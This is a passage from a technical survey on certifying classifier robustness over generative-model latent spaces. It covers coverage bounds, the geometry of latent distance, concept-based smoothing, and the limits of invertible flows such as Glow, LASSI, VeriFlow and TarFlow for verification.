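The proof adds nothing if we only want to limit the average failure rate of one fixed classifier on single images. We could have run f on the same 10,000 labelled images, and if it made no mistakes, we would have obtained the same limit without a generator or a proof. This direct test is also easier to pass, because f may be correct on images that no certificate covers.

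The proof does add something when the margin is a larger R instead of r, because every covered image then also keeps its output under any pixel change smaller than R − r. The coverage limit also depends only on the generator and Z, so an engineer can measure it once and then adjust the classifier until the proof succeeds, without reusing the test images. Repeatedly adjusting the classifier against a direct test would make the test's result too optimistic.

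The benefit is largest for controllers, whose successive images depend on their earlier actions. Suppose the proof covers every path of the braking system with margin r, and a stop takes five seconds, or 100 images. If each held-out image comes from a random moment of a different stop, the probability that a stop includes any uncovered image is at most 100q, or 3%. That is a weak guarantee, and reducing the bound to 0.03% would take a million held-out images. A direct test would have to observe complete stops, but 10,000 of them without a collision would bound the failure rate at 0.03%. Those stops would test only one controller, however, while the coverage data could be reused for another that encounters similar images.

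Ma and colleagues combine sampling with proof in a different place. They draw N starting states at random and verify each one for all latent codes. If a share v of these proofs succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of starting in a safe state is at least

v − √(ln(2/δ)/2N).

With N = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the deduction is about 1.4 percentage points. The sample consists of states, so the bound still depends on the assumption that every camera image lies within ε of the range. Held-out images would test that assumption, but they could support it only for most images.

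Even within a limit of 0.03%, a camera that records 20 images per second could produce an uncovered image about every three minutes. The calculation also requires independent images. Consecutive frames from one journey are nearly identical, so ten thousand of them may carry no more information than a few dozen separate photographs.

The limit applies only to the conditions from which the held-out images came. If those images all show one stretch of runway by day, q could be close to 100% at night, and neither the daytime sample nor more images taken under the same conditions would reveal it. If 1% of future images come from a condition missing from the sample, the failure rate could rise by one percentage point, more than thirty times the original limit.

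The limit gives no protection against an adversary beyond the certified margin. It describes how often uncovered images turn up by chance, but someone who can paint a marking on the runway, or alter the camera's signal by more than the margin allows, can present an uncovered image every time. An attacker needs only one uncovered image that makes the controller fail, so it does not matter whether such images make up 0.03% of ordinary traffic or a millionth of it.

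## Does distance in latent space track change in meaning?

A latent ball of radius 0.5 contains every code within 0.5 of its centre, however much the decoded images differ. Treating the radius as a measure of robustness assumes that steps of equal length change the image about equally and that no step inside the ball should change the label, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee either.

### How far a latent step moves the image

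The Jacobian J of a generator at a code z is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent coordinate. As *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) explains, it maps small latent steps to small image steps. When the code moves by dz, the image moves by about J dz, and the squared length of that movement is

‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz.

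The pull-back metric, JᵀJ, measures a latent step by the length of the image change it causes. For autoencoders whose decoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel, *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) derives the expected metric, J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ, which also counts changes in the decoder's uncertainty.

Each eigenvector of the metric is a direction in latent space, and the square root of its eigenvalue is how much the image changes per unit step in that direction. If the eigenvalues differ, the generator maps a small latent ball to a stretched ellipsoid of images.

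Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, computed the latent-space metric for seven GANs. They measured the distance between images using a neural network's features, which approximates human judgements of similarity. The metric's eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. In BigGAN they spanned more than 6, so two latent steps of equal length can differ more than a thousandfold in their effect on the image. Directions with the largest eigenvalues often changed the pose, sex or age of a face, while those with small eigenvalues changed shading or background details.

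Wang and Ponce then showed 185 people images shifted along different directions. When the shift followed one of the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, 93.5% of participants saw a change. For the ten with the smallest, only 48.5% did, even though the steps were 5 to 10 times longer. A ball small enough to keep a face's apparent age fixed therefore excludes long steps in other directions that many people would not notice.

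Random sampling tends to miss differences in sensitivity between directions. The squared rate of change in a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, and its variance is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues, where n is the number of latent coordinates. With 256 coordinates, that is less than 1%. An engineer who tries a few hundred random steps will see them all change the image by similar amounts, and will probably never try the most sensitive direction.

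One could replace the ball with an ellipsoid that is short in sensitive directions and long in the others. The metric is fairly similar across BigGAN's latent space, so a single ellipsoid shape might do for all codes. But with a thousandfold ratio, an ellipsoid that extends 0.1 in the most sensitive direction extends 100 in the least sensitive one. That is far outside the range of codes a Gaussian ordinarily produces, and the linear approximation J dz no longer holds there.

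### Why measuring the image change is not enough

The pull-back metric has the same faults as the distance it uses on images. With pixel distance, shifting a whole photograph by one pixel counts as a large change, as it does for a pixel ball. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) calls it an open question whether image space is meaningful for this purpose, and considers applying the metric to the features of another network instead.

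Features have their own problems. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) searched a GAN's latent space for small changes that switch a classifier's answer, for instance from "cat" to "dog". Ideally, the new image shows a dog. They scored this with a semantic margin, which is positive when the image lies among real images of the target class.

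A search guided by the pixel pull-back metric switched the classifier's answer in 96% of cases, but the average margin was only 0.03. With features from the classifier itself, the figures were 94% and 0.05. Most of the label changes therefore came with little evidence that the animal had changed. Zaher and colleagues' own method, which takes its features from a network trained to resist adversarial changes, switched the answer in 95% of cases with a margin of 0.74. This comparison somewhat favors their method, because the margin also uses robust features. The method also starts from a path to a real image of the target class, so the metric may not explain all of the improvement.

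### The same images with different neighbours

Even if everyone agreed on how to compare images, latent distance would remain partly arbitrary. Let T be a one-to-one map of the latent space onto itself that preserves the Gaussian, so that T(z) is standard Gaussian whenever z is. Define a second generator by

G′(z) = G(T(z)).

Since G′ applies G to a Gaussian code, the two generators produce the same images with the same probabilities. Neither a coverage score nor a GAN's discriminator can therefore be used to distinguish them. But an image that had the code z₀ under G has the code T⁻¹(z₀) under G′, and the images with nearby codes may be different.

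If T is a rotation, distances stay the same and so does every ball. A twist of the plane is different. In polar coordinates, let

T(r, θ) = (r, θ + πr),

which turns each circle around the origin by an angle proportional to its radius. For a Gaussian code, every angle is equally likely at any given radius. Adding a fixed amount to such an angle leaves it equally likely to take any value, and r doesn't change, so T preserves the Gaussian.

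Suppose G generates cats from codes with a positive first coordinate and dogs from the rest. T rotates the code (2, 0) by 360 degrees, so G and G′ generate the same cat from it. Under G, this code is 2 away from the boundary between cats and dogs. Under G′, the code (1.5, 0) is rotated by 270 degrees and lands on the boundary, while (1, 0) is rotated by 180 degrees and produces a dog. For a classifier that makes no mistakes, the largest certifiable radius around this cat therefore falls from 2 to just under 0.5. A faster twist can make the radius arbitrarily small, and in a latent space with more dimensions we can twist any two of the coordinates.

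Training is unlikely to produce a strong twist by itself, because G′ is steeper than G. At radius 2, a small outward step in z moves T(z) more than six times as far. But milder differences appear between training runs. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, 2025) trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point and measured the latent distance between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this for handwritten digits with two latent coordinates and for faces with 64. The straight-line distance varied considerably between models.

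Geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between two images that stays within the generator's range, varied significantly less on both datasets. Syrota and colleagues prove that any two generators with the same output distribution give the same geodesic distances, provided that both are smooth and one-to-one, have the same range, and have a Jacobian of full rank. The twist illustrates why, since G and G′ have the same range and therefore the same paths through it. Straight-line distances can be the same for all such generators only if the range has no curvature.

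The theorem shows that geodesic distance doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of latent coordinates, but someone still has to choose the distance on images. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that most data come with natural units of measurement. Their argument is more convincing for data from instruments than for photographs, where the natural unit is pixel brightness. Certifying a geodesic ball is also difficult in practice because it is generally a curved region of latent space, while the verification methods described so far take segments, boxes or other simple shapes, and randomized smoothing certifies an ordinary ball. Ordinary autoencoders also need not be one-to-one, although geodesic distance was still the more stable of the two distances for the face model, which wasn't guaranteed to be one-to-one.

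### How large can a latent radius be?

A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues limits the latent radius for every classifier, and it needs no assumption about how smooth the generator is. Take the codes that the classifier assigns to class i, and let A be all the other codes. Write the probability of A as Φ(aᵢ). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the codes within η of A, including A itself, have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + η). So the codes of class i that have no other label within η make up at most 1 − Φ(aᵢ + η). Adding this up over the classes gives

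share of codes with a radius above η ≤ Σᵢ [1 − Φ(aᵢ + η)].

If no class has more than half of the codes, Fawzi and colleagues simplify the result. The share of codes within η of a change of label is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2),

which is 83% for η = 2. The simplification gives away quite a lot. The exact sum is least restrictive when two classes have half of the codes each, and even then the share is 95%.

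| Latent distance | Codes within it of a change of label, two equal classes | Ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 38% | at least 63% |
| 1 | at least 68% | at least 89% |
| 2 | at least 95% | at least 99.5% |

These figures don't depend on the number of latent coordinates, but the typical length of a code does. A Gaussian code with 512 coordinates has a length of about √512, or 22.6, and two random codes are about 32 apart. A step of length 2 is therefore about 9% of a typical code's length, and for nearly all codes some step of length 2 changes the label.

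A random step in latent space usually does not change a classifier's label. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate moves a 512-dimensional code by about 2.3, but the classifier's votes under such noise can still be almost unanimous. The inequality concerns the most damaging direction, which random noise almost never follows. It also applies to the majority vote, because the vote assigns a label to every code. If no class wins the vote on more than half of the codes, no amount of sampling can certify a radius above 2 for more than 5% of them.

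Real classifiers are much less robust than the limit permits. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest latent step that changed a classifier's output, using a GAN with 100 latent coordinates and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Under the limit, a quarter of the images can change label within a latent distance of about 0.16. The measured distance for the three networks they tested was between 0.025 and 0.036, and it was highest with adversarial training.

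The same calculation applies if people assign the labels. Suppose every generated image has a correct label and no label covers more than half of the images. Then at least 95% of the images lie within a latent distance of 2 from an image with a different correct label. The classifier's output should change somewhere in a ball of radius 2 around such an image, so a proof that the output stays constant there would prove that the classifier is wrong somewhere in the ball. Like Fawzi and colleagues' limit on image distances, this argument does not cover conditional generators.

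### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A failed proof is also easy to misread when Z crosses a true class boundary, because the "counterexample" may be an input that the classifier labelled correctly. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's terms, a single ball can be both loose and incomplete, since it may extend too far in the direction that turns a 3 into an 8 and not far enough in the direction that thickens the pen stroke.

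Software testing research offers some evidence of how often labels change. Test generators start from an image with a known label, alter it until the classifier's output changes, and report an error on the assumption that the correct label is unchanged. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) checked this assumption for five generators on three classification tasks, with the help of 220 people. One of them, Sinvad, adds Gaussian noise to a single latent coordinate at a time.

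An image counts as valid here if a person can confidently give it some label from the task, so a clear 8 is valid even if the test generator made it from a 3. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid and agreed with people 78% of the time, but the images did not always keep their original label. The checks cannot detect a changed label because they measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs an image, and it may reconstruct the 8 perfectly.

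For that reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) relied on human judgement alone, with 364 participants and 15 test generators. The study also scaled its steps to each model's range of latent values, because a fixed step would not be comparable across models. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets people answer "unsure" and reports how often they do. That option matters for latent balls because a continuous path from a 3 to an 8 passes through images that are neither digit, and no constant label is right for those images.

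We can't estimate from these studies what share of a ball has a different correct label. Test generators search for images where the classifier's output changes, and a good classifier's output changes when the digit does, so label changes are over-represented among the images they find. To check a particular Z, an engineer would have to sample codes from it and have people label the decoded images.

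### The same classifiers certified in two spaces

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness both by latent distance and by the number of named attributes that change. It compares a standard image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing and then predicts the class from them. Both classifiers are built on the ResNet-50 network.

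A small autoencoder inserted into the middle of a GAN makes it possible to control the attributes. It translates the GAN's internal features into a list of concepts, each either present or absent, and back again. A geometric change adds noise to the latent code, while a semantic change flips randomly chosen concepts and generates the resulting image. The experiments used 15 concepts for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and 18 for RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of objects and animals.

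They used only generated images on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. The table shows how often each classifier then changed its answer.

| Change | Birds: standard | Birds: concept model | RIVAL-10: standard | RIVAL-10: concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
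| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

Noise of size 0.3 changed three quarters of the answers about birds and none of the answers on RIVAL-10. In both cases it changed about two concepts on average, according to classifiers trained to detect them. At size 0.8, the noise changed 8.4 of the 18 concepts on RIVAL-10 but almost none of the answers. So the same latent distance, or the same number of changed concepts, can go with very different numbers of changed answers. Bird species resemble each other far more than the RIVAL-10 classes do, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two datasets also have different generators.

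Zhang, Hu and colleagues then certified both classifiers by randomized smoothing. In latent space they used Gaussian noise and the usual radius. In concept space they switched each concept independently with probability ρ and certified a number Δ such that any Δ switches leave the vote unchanged. The next table gives average certified radii for the largest noise levels, a latent standard deviation of 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. They also made RIVAL-10 harder by adding five classes, either similar or dissimilar to the original ten.

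| Task | Latent radius: standard | Latent radius: concept model | Concept switches: standard | Concept switches: concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| RIVAL-10 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| With 5 dissimilar classes | 0.722 | 0.728 | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| With 5 similar classes | 0.702 | 0.696 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

With five dissimilar classes, the concept model has the larger latent radius but tolerates fewer concept switches, while with five similar classes it has the smaller radius but tolerates more switches. These gaps are about as large as the variation between random subsets of test images, so they are weak evidence by themselves. On RIVAL-10, both latent radii are at the maximum possible with 1,000 noisy runs, so the fact that they are identical is not evidence of equal robustness.

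Attacks on the bird classifiers showed a clearer contrast. The concept model was more robust than the standard one to changes in the latent code, but less robust to changes in the concepts. An engineer choosing between the two would first have to decide which kind of change matters.

The averages also leave out the images on which the vote was wrong or too close to call. For birds, at the noise level in the table, they exclude 38% of images for the standard classifier and 43% for the concept model. The average concept certificate for birds is 0.009, so hardly any image has a guarantee against even one switched concept.

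It is less clear that a guarantee is desirable there. People tell bird species apart by wing colour and bill shape, so switching such a concept may change the species of the bird in the picture. The study counts every changed answer as instability and includes no human check of whether the species had changed. After one switch, 42.7% of answers changed, and some of the new answers may have been correct. Zhang, Hu and colleagues do warn that results may differ for real images outside the generator's range.

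### Are chosen directions more meaningful than balls?

A latent certificate does not have to cover a whole ball of latent points. GCERT, for example, certifies segments in chosen directions. It restructures the latent space first because, as *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* acknowledges, moving through an ordinary latent space changes an image's content arbitrarily.

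Certifying a segment along a chosen direction, instead of a ball, avoids the limit on radii. If the label depends only on the first latent coordinate, a step of any length along the second leaves it unchanged. A segment can also include large harmless changes that a ball has to leave out. This approach works if the chosen direction really has the meaning that the engineer gives it.

The generated distribution alone cannot establish what a latent direction means. Suppose the first coordinate controls pose and the second controls lighting. If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, each coordinate changes both pose and lighting, while the generator still produces the same images with the same probabilities. Rotation keeps the same images together in each ball, so in this respect directions are even more arbitrary than balls. Syrota and colleagues note that disentanglement, which aims to give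 each factor its own coordinate, is known to be impossible in general without labels or extra assumptions, although experiments have recovered some factors in practice. Labels can establish what directions mean for the factors they cover.

Wang and Ponce's survey is a rough test of directions found without labels. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how similar a direction's effect was across five images. The top eigenvectors averaged 6.72, and random directions at right angles to the top 15 averaged 6.42. Participants found the two kinds about equally hard to describe. The eigenvectors therefore have a consistent effect across images, but it is only slightly more consistent than that of nearly random directions.

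Orthogonal latent directions don't necessarily produce independent changes in the image either. Wang and Ponce point out that we can add to any direction a component that hardly changes the image. The new direction has nearly the same effect as the old one, even if the angle between them is large. GCERT represents different kinds of change by orthogonal directions, so evidence that those changes are independent has to come from the images.

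A further difficulty is that the correct label may change in the bird experiment even though every switch there has a name that people understand. Whether the output should stay constant depends on the task as well as the direction. If a segment closes a person's eyes, a face recognition system should give the same answer all along it, but for a system that detects drowsy drivers, a proof of constant output would show that the system fails to detect the eyes closing.

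People can inspect a segment, which is a large practical advantage. An engineer can generate thirty images along it, ask people whether anything else changes and where the label stops being right, and shorten the segment accordingly. Nobody can inspect every corner of a 512-dimensional box, because it has 2⁵¹² of them.

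## Do invertible flows remove the range gap?

An engineer who chooses a direction in a GAN's latent space still needs a code for the photograph, and usually no code reproduces it exactly. Invertible flows avoid this problem because a computer can undo each of their steps.

### How a coupling layer works

Many image flows use coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input x into two parts, leaves the first part alone, and adds to the second an amount that depends on the first:

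y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁).

To undo the layer, we compute the same amount from the unchanged part and subtract it:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁).

The function t can be any neural network, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting t. If t squares its input, for example, the layer turns (3, 5) into (3, 14). Subtracting 3² from 14 gives back the 5, even though squaring is not one-to-one. The next layer changes the part that this one left unchanged.

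An additive layer works as described above. An affine layer also multiplies x₂ by a factor s(x₁) that is never zero, and its inverse divides by that factor. Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, combines affine layers with a learned mixing of the channels.

We can run a flow's layers backwards on any image x to get a code z, and running them forwards on z returns x. Every image is therefore in the flow's range, and the representation error is zero whatever the flow learned in training. But the code is as long as the image, which means 12,288 numbers for a 64 × 64 colour image. The latent proofs for steering and taxiing used codes of two to eight numbers.

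Asim and colleagues tested the advantage in 2019. They trained Glow and GANs on CelebA faces, then compared how well each recovered faces not used in training from incomplete measurements. With more measurements, the GANs soon stopped improving, while Glow kept improving. Glow also preserved the glasses and beard that a GAN had removed from one man's face.

The GANs in this comparison are now old, and the result is weaker evidence about what the flow had learned than it may seem. On the unfamiliar faces, an untrained network fitted separately to each photograph did about as well as Glow. Glow's architecture allows every image, and as Asim and colleagues write, "every undesired image is also in the range". Glow could therefore reproduce a beard even if it had not learned how beards vary.

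### A certificate that starts from a photograph

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, used Glow to certify fairness. They wanted a face classifier to give the same answer for any two people who differ only in, say, skin tone. Their method, LASSI, works in four steps:

1. Glow encodes the photograph x as z.
2. The certified set is the segment of codes z + t·a, where a is the direction for skin tone and t runs from −ε to ε.
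3. A second network, R, turns each code into 512 numbers. Its training pulls the results for codes on the segment close together. The system then adds random noise to t many times and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. This procedure, called center smoothing, gives a bound d on how far the centre can move as the code moves from z to any other point of the segment.
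4. Randomized smoothing certifies a radius around the centre for the final classifier. If the radius exceeds d, the answer is the same along the whole segment.

The photograph itself is the point t = 0, so the certificate covers the real image, not just a reconstruction. The deployed system also encodes and smooths the input as the certificate assumes, which a GAN without an exact encoder does not allow.

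The certificate holds with at least 98.9% probability. As a check, Peychev and colleagues compared the answers at the two ends of each segment with the answer for the photograph. In 8 of 150 trained models, these answers differed for one certified photograph out of 312, which is within the permitted error.

For detecting smiles in 64 × 64 photographs, LASSI certified 98.0% of the test images against changes along the "pale skin" direction, compared with 0.6% for a standard version of the same system. When Peychev and colleagues combined skin tone, age and blond hair, LASSI certified 86.5%. At 128 × 128 pixels, it certified 70.6% for skin tone alone, with large differences between training runs.

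These percentages include photographs on which the classifier is consistently wrong. A classifier that answered "smiling" for every image would be certified on all of them, so accuracy matters too. LASSI's accuracy was 85.9%, close to the standard version's 86.3% but about five percentage points below the 90.9% of an ordinary ResNet-18 working directly on the photographs.

### Who vouches for the direction?

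Peychev and colleagues assign the choice of flow, direction and ε to a "data regulator", who decides which people count as similar. In their experiments, they took this role themselves. They computed the direction *a* by taking the average code of the CelebA faces labelled as pale and subtracting the average code of the others. If pale people in CelebA also tend to have a different hair colour or more make-up, moving along *a* changes those features too.

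They repeated the smile experiment with a direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that detects pale skin from the code. The table gives the share of photographs certified with each direction.

| Direction for "pale skin" | Standard system | Trained on generated variants too | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of average codes | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| Perpendicular to the classifier's boundary | 34.0% | 90.3% | 98.8% |

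The first segment extends 11.5 on either side of the photograph's code and the second extends 10, so their lengths are unlikely to explain much of this. A third way of computing the direction raised the standard system's share to 89.0%. A regulator could therefore find the same system almost entirely uncertifiable or mostly certifiable for "pale skin", depending on how the direction is computed, which the attribute's name does not specify.

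CelebA cannot settle the question either, because it has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones. Peychev and colleagues therefore ran another test on computer-drawn objects, for which they had the true image at each of 15 orientations. They certified a colour classifier against changes of orientation in Glow's latent space and checked its predictions on the true images. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 objects. The classifier's prediction changed across the true orientations for only one object, which LASSI had not certified at any orientation.

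This is the right kind of test because it compares the certificate with images the flow did not generate. However, only one object failed, so there was hardly any chance of finding a false certificate. The directions also came from images labelled with the true orientation, and simple objects on plain backgrounds vary far less than faces.

For a face, a gap remains between generated and real variations. A second photograph of the same person with a paler complexion has an exact code, but the certificate covers it only if that code lies on the chosen segment, a line in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Sensor noise alone would almost certainly move it off the line. Extending the guarantee to the second photograph again requires a margin δ, now measured from the photograph to the images on the segment instead of to the flow's whole range. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the segment may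 omit people whom a human observer would consider similar, and that the certificates may not always transfer to the real world.

### Making the most probable images a simple set

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) try to certify all the likely inputs at once, rather than variations of one photograph. They need a set of codes that contains most of the data and that a verification program can describe.

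A ball around the origin of the latent space contains the most probable codes, but these do not always produce the most probable images. The probability density of an image is

p(G(z)) = p₀(z) / |det J(z)|,

where p₀ is the density of the codes and the determinant of the Jacobian J measures how much G expands volume near z. Suppose there is one latent coordinate with a Gaussian distribution. The density is 0.40 at the code 0 and 0.054 at the code 2. If G stretches distances tenfold near 0 and halves them near 2, the densities of the two images are 0.040 and 0.108, so the less probable code gives the more probable image.

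VeriFlow prevents this reversal by keeping the determinant constant. An additive coupling layer moves values without changing volume, so its determinant is always 1. Abu Zaid and colleagues combine such layers with invertible linear maps, whose determinants are also constant. The order of the densities is then the same for codes and images. They also choose a distribution of codes that depends only on the sum of the absolute values,

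‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|,

and decreases as this sum grows. The most probable images with total probability q are then exactly the images of the codes with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r(q), where r(q) is the value that the sum stays below with probability q. Linear inequalities describe this set. Since t is a ReLU network, the whole flow is also piecewise linear, and exact verification programs can handle it.

This also avoids some of the arbitrariness of latent distance. If two flows of this kind produce the same distribution of images, the same images are most probable under both, even if the flows arrange the codes differently. A ball around a particular photograph's code, however, can contain different images in each flow.

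### Does the region match the data?

The region is useful only if the codes of real images follow the distribution the flow assumes. In the version published in 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a separate flow for each digit. They first compared the distribution of ‖z‖₁ for real images with the intended one. For the digit 0, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.0375. A region meant to contain 90% of the zeros would therefore contain between about 86% and 94% of those tested. The difference between the distributions was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). Results for the other digits were similar, though not all passed the test.

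They then tested whether the codes spread out evenly in all directions, and the codes failed. Each of the 784 coordinates should be positive as often as negative, but only about half passed a test of this. A second test, which ignores the signs, gave a p-value of practically zero.

So the region contains about the right share of real zeros, but they are concentrated in some parts of it and absent from others. In many dimensions, the empty part can be very large. If real codes were always positive in just ten coordinates, they would occupy at most 1/1,024 of the region. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the region probably also contains images unlike the data.

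This kind of error makes the region too large. A successful proof still covers the real images inside the region, but it is harder to obtain because the classifier must also output "0" on images that nobody would call a zero.

If the distribution of ‖z‖₁ is slightly off, Abu Zaid and colleagues adjust the threshold until the region contains the desired share of a held-out set. Invertibility helps here because we can encode each held-out photograph and check whether its code is in the region. With a GAN, we would have to search for the generated image nearest to each photograph and then prove the property with a pixel margin. If the flow's region contains the codes of all 10,000 independent held-out zeros, the earlier limit of 0.03% on uncovered images applies.

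The proofs have not yet covered such a region. Abu Zaid and colleagues wanted to show that every likely image of a zero keeps its label under any small pixel change, which would combine generated variation with pixel noise. The verification program behaved erratically when they joined several networks, so they replaced the region with a small box that contained less than 1% of it. Even a complete proof for that box would leave out nearly all real zeros.

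The proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate pixel certificates. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe these running times as possibly optimistic for the full region. The flow had one block with one coupling layer, and the classifier had two layers and an accuracy of 91%. In the 2024 version, which used digits of only 10 × 10 pixels, the proofs also covered only part of the most probable 1%. As that part grew, one program reached its 200-second limit on a problem that a less precise program solved in 20 milliseconds.

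The same version gives better evidence that flows help find informative failures. Abu Zaid and colleagues searched for images that a classifier labels as 7 or 8 with low confidence. Without the flow, the search returned noise. With the flow and the search restricted to likely codes, it returned recognisable digits. However, they note that autoencoders produce similar-looking counterexamples.

### Probable images that do not belong

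A flow can assign high probability density to images that do not resemble its training data. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that flows trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images.

High-dimensional geometry makes this less surprising. A Gaussian code with 12,288 coordinates almost always has a Euclidean length close to 111. A code of length 100 has a density about e¹¹⁴⁴ times as high, but random codes are almost never that short because the region near the centre has too little volume to make up for the difference. A ball that contains the typical codes also contains all the shorter ones, and images unrelated to the data may have codes among these shorter ones.

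Removing the centre of the ball would leave a shell, which is not convex, so a verification program that works with convex sets would have to divide it into pieces. The shell could still contain unrelated images, because their codes can also have typical length.

Density also depends on the scale we use for brightness. Replacing each pixel value with its square root is reversible, but it expands some volumes more than others, so it can change which of two images has the higher density. Which images count as "the most probable 99%" therefore depends on the brightness scale, much as latent distance depends on the choice of coordinates.

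Another problem with flows whose determinant varies is that they can assign probable codes to improbable images. Asim and colleagues trained a flow on points in the plane and found that some highly probable codes produce points in the gaps between clusters. Such regions had a low total probability, which makes them less of a concern for recovering photographs. But a proof that must hold for every code in a ball still has to cover any of these codes in the ball.

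### When the inverse fails numerically

The claim that a flow reproduces every image assumes exact arithmetic. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that rounding errors can make the reconstruction fail. In one of their examples, each affine layer multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789, so its inverse multiplies any error by ten. In single precision, a rounding error of about 10⁻⁸ grows to about 1 after eight inverse layers, as large as the original number.

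A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 encoded and decoded 10,000 images from each of several datasets. The comparison model was a Residual Flow, whose layers have limited steepness in both directions.

| Images | Glow: infinite error | Glow: average error on the rest | Residual Flow: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
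| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |

Glow was extremely accurate on images like its training data, but failed completely on more than a third of the Tiny-ImageNet photographs. Flows are supposed to have an advantage over GANs on precisely such unfamiliar images. The Residual Flow never failed in this way, and its errors are small compared with the representation errors of GANs.

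A flow can also fail to reconstruct inputs close to its training data. Behrmann and colleagues searched among inputs that differ from a training photograph by less than one brightness level per pixel, and found some that a flow trained on faces could not reconstruct. A system can detect such failures by decoding each code and comparing the result with the input.

Additive layers and their inverses provably have a limit on steepness that holds for all inputs, while affine layers have no such limit. VeriFlow uses additive coupling layers, which are therefore safer, and LASSI's Glow model uses affine ones. However, a flow has to be steep to separate distinct clusters of images, so limiting steepness makes this harder.

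### Flows at high resolution

Interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models improved, according to *Image Generation Models*, a technical history from 2026, which credits the revival to TarFlow. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced this design, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art among flows. TarFlow divides an image into patches and transforms them in order:

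zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ).

A transformer computes μᵢ and αᵢ from the earlier patches. To invert the layer, the program recovers the first patch, uses it to compute μ and α for the second, and so on. The next layer processes the patches in the opposite order.

TarFlow works directly on pixels, at sizes up to 256 × 256, so in exact arithmetic its representation error is zero. But Zhai and colleagues obtained good pictures only by adding noise to the training images. The flow therefore generates noisy images, and a separate step removes the noise:

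x = y + σ² ∇ log p(y),

where y is the flow's output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Invertibility applies to y, and nothing guarantees that the cleaned pictures include every photograph.

Certifying the flow alone, without the cleaning step, would give a proof mostly about noisy images. Zhai and colleagues found that noise with a σ of about 0.05 worked best for pixel values from −1 to 1. For a 64 × 64 colour image, this noise has a length of about 2.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, nearly the same as the reconstruction error of 2.9 in the earlier worked example. TarFlow's layers also rescale by a learned factor, as affine coupling layers do, so its inverse could become unstable in the same way, but Behrmann and colleagues did not analyse flows that, like TarFlow, work patch by patch.

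*STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor with 3.8 billion parameters, gives up exact reconstruction. Gu and colleagues use an existing autoencoder to compress each 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid, then train the flow on the compressed codes. The flow can produce every such code exactly, but a decoder must then turn the code into a picture. If each grid position holds four numbers, as in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the decoder's range has at most 4,096 dimensions, while the images have 196,608 values. Most photographs are therefore outside the range again. Gu and colleagues describe the reconstruction as approximate, and they add noise to the codes and retrain the decoder to handle the noise.

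The proof methods described so far cannot handle TarFlow or STARFlow. VeriFlow's proofs used flows with at most three coupling layers, all piecewise linear, while these two models stack large transformers with exponentials in every layer.

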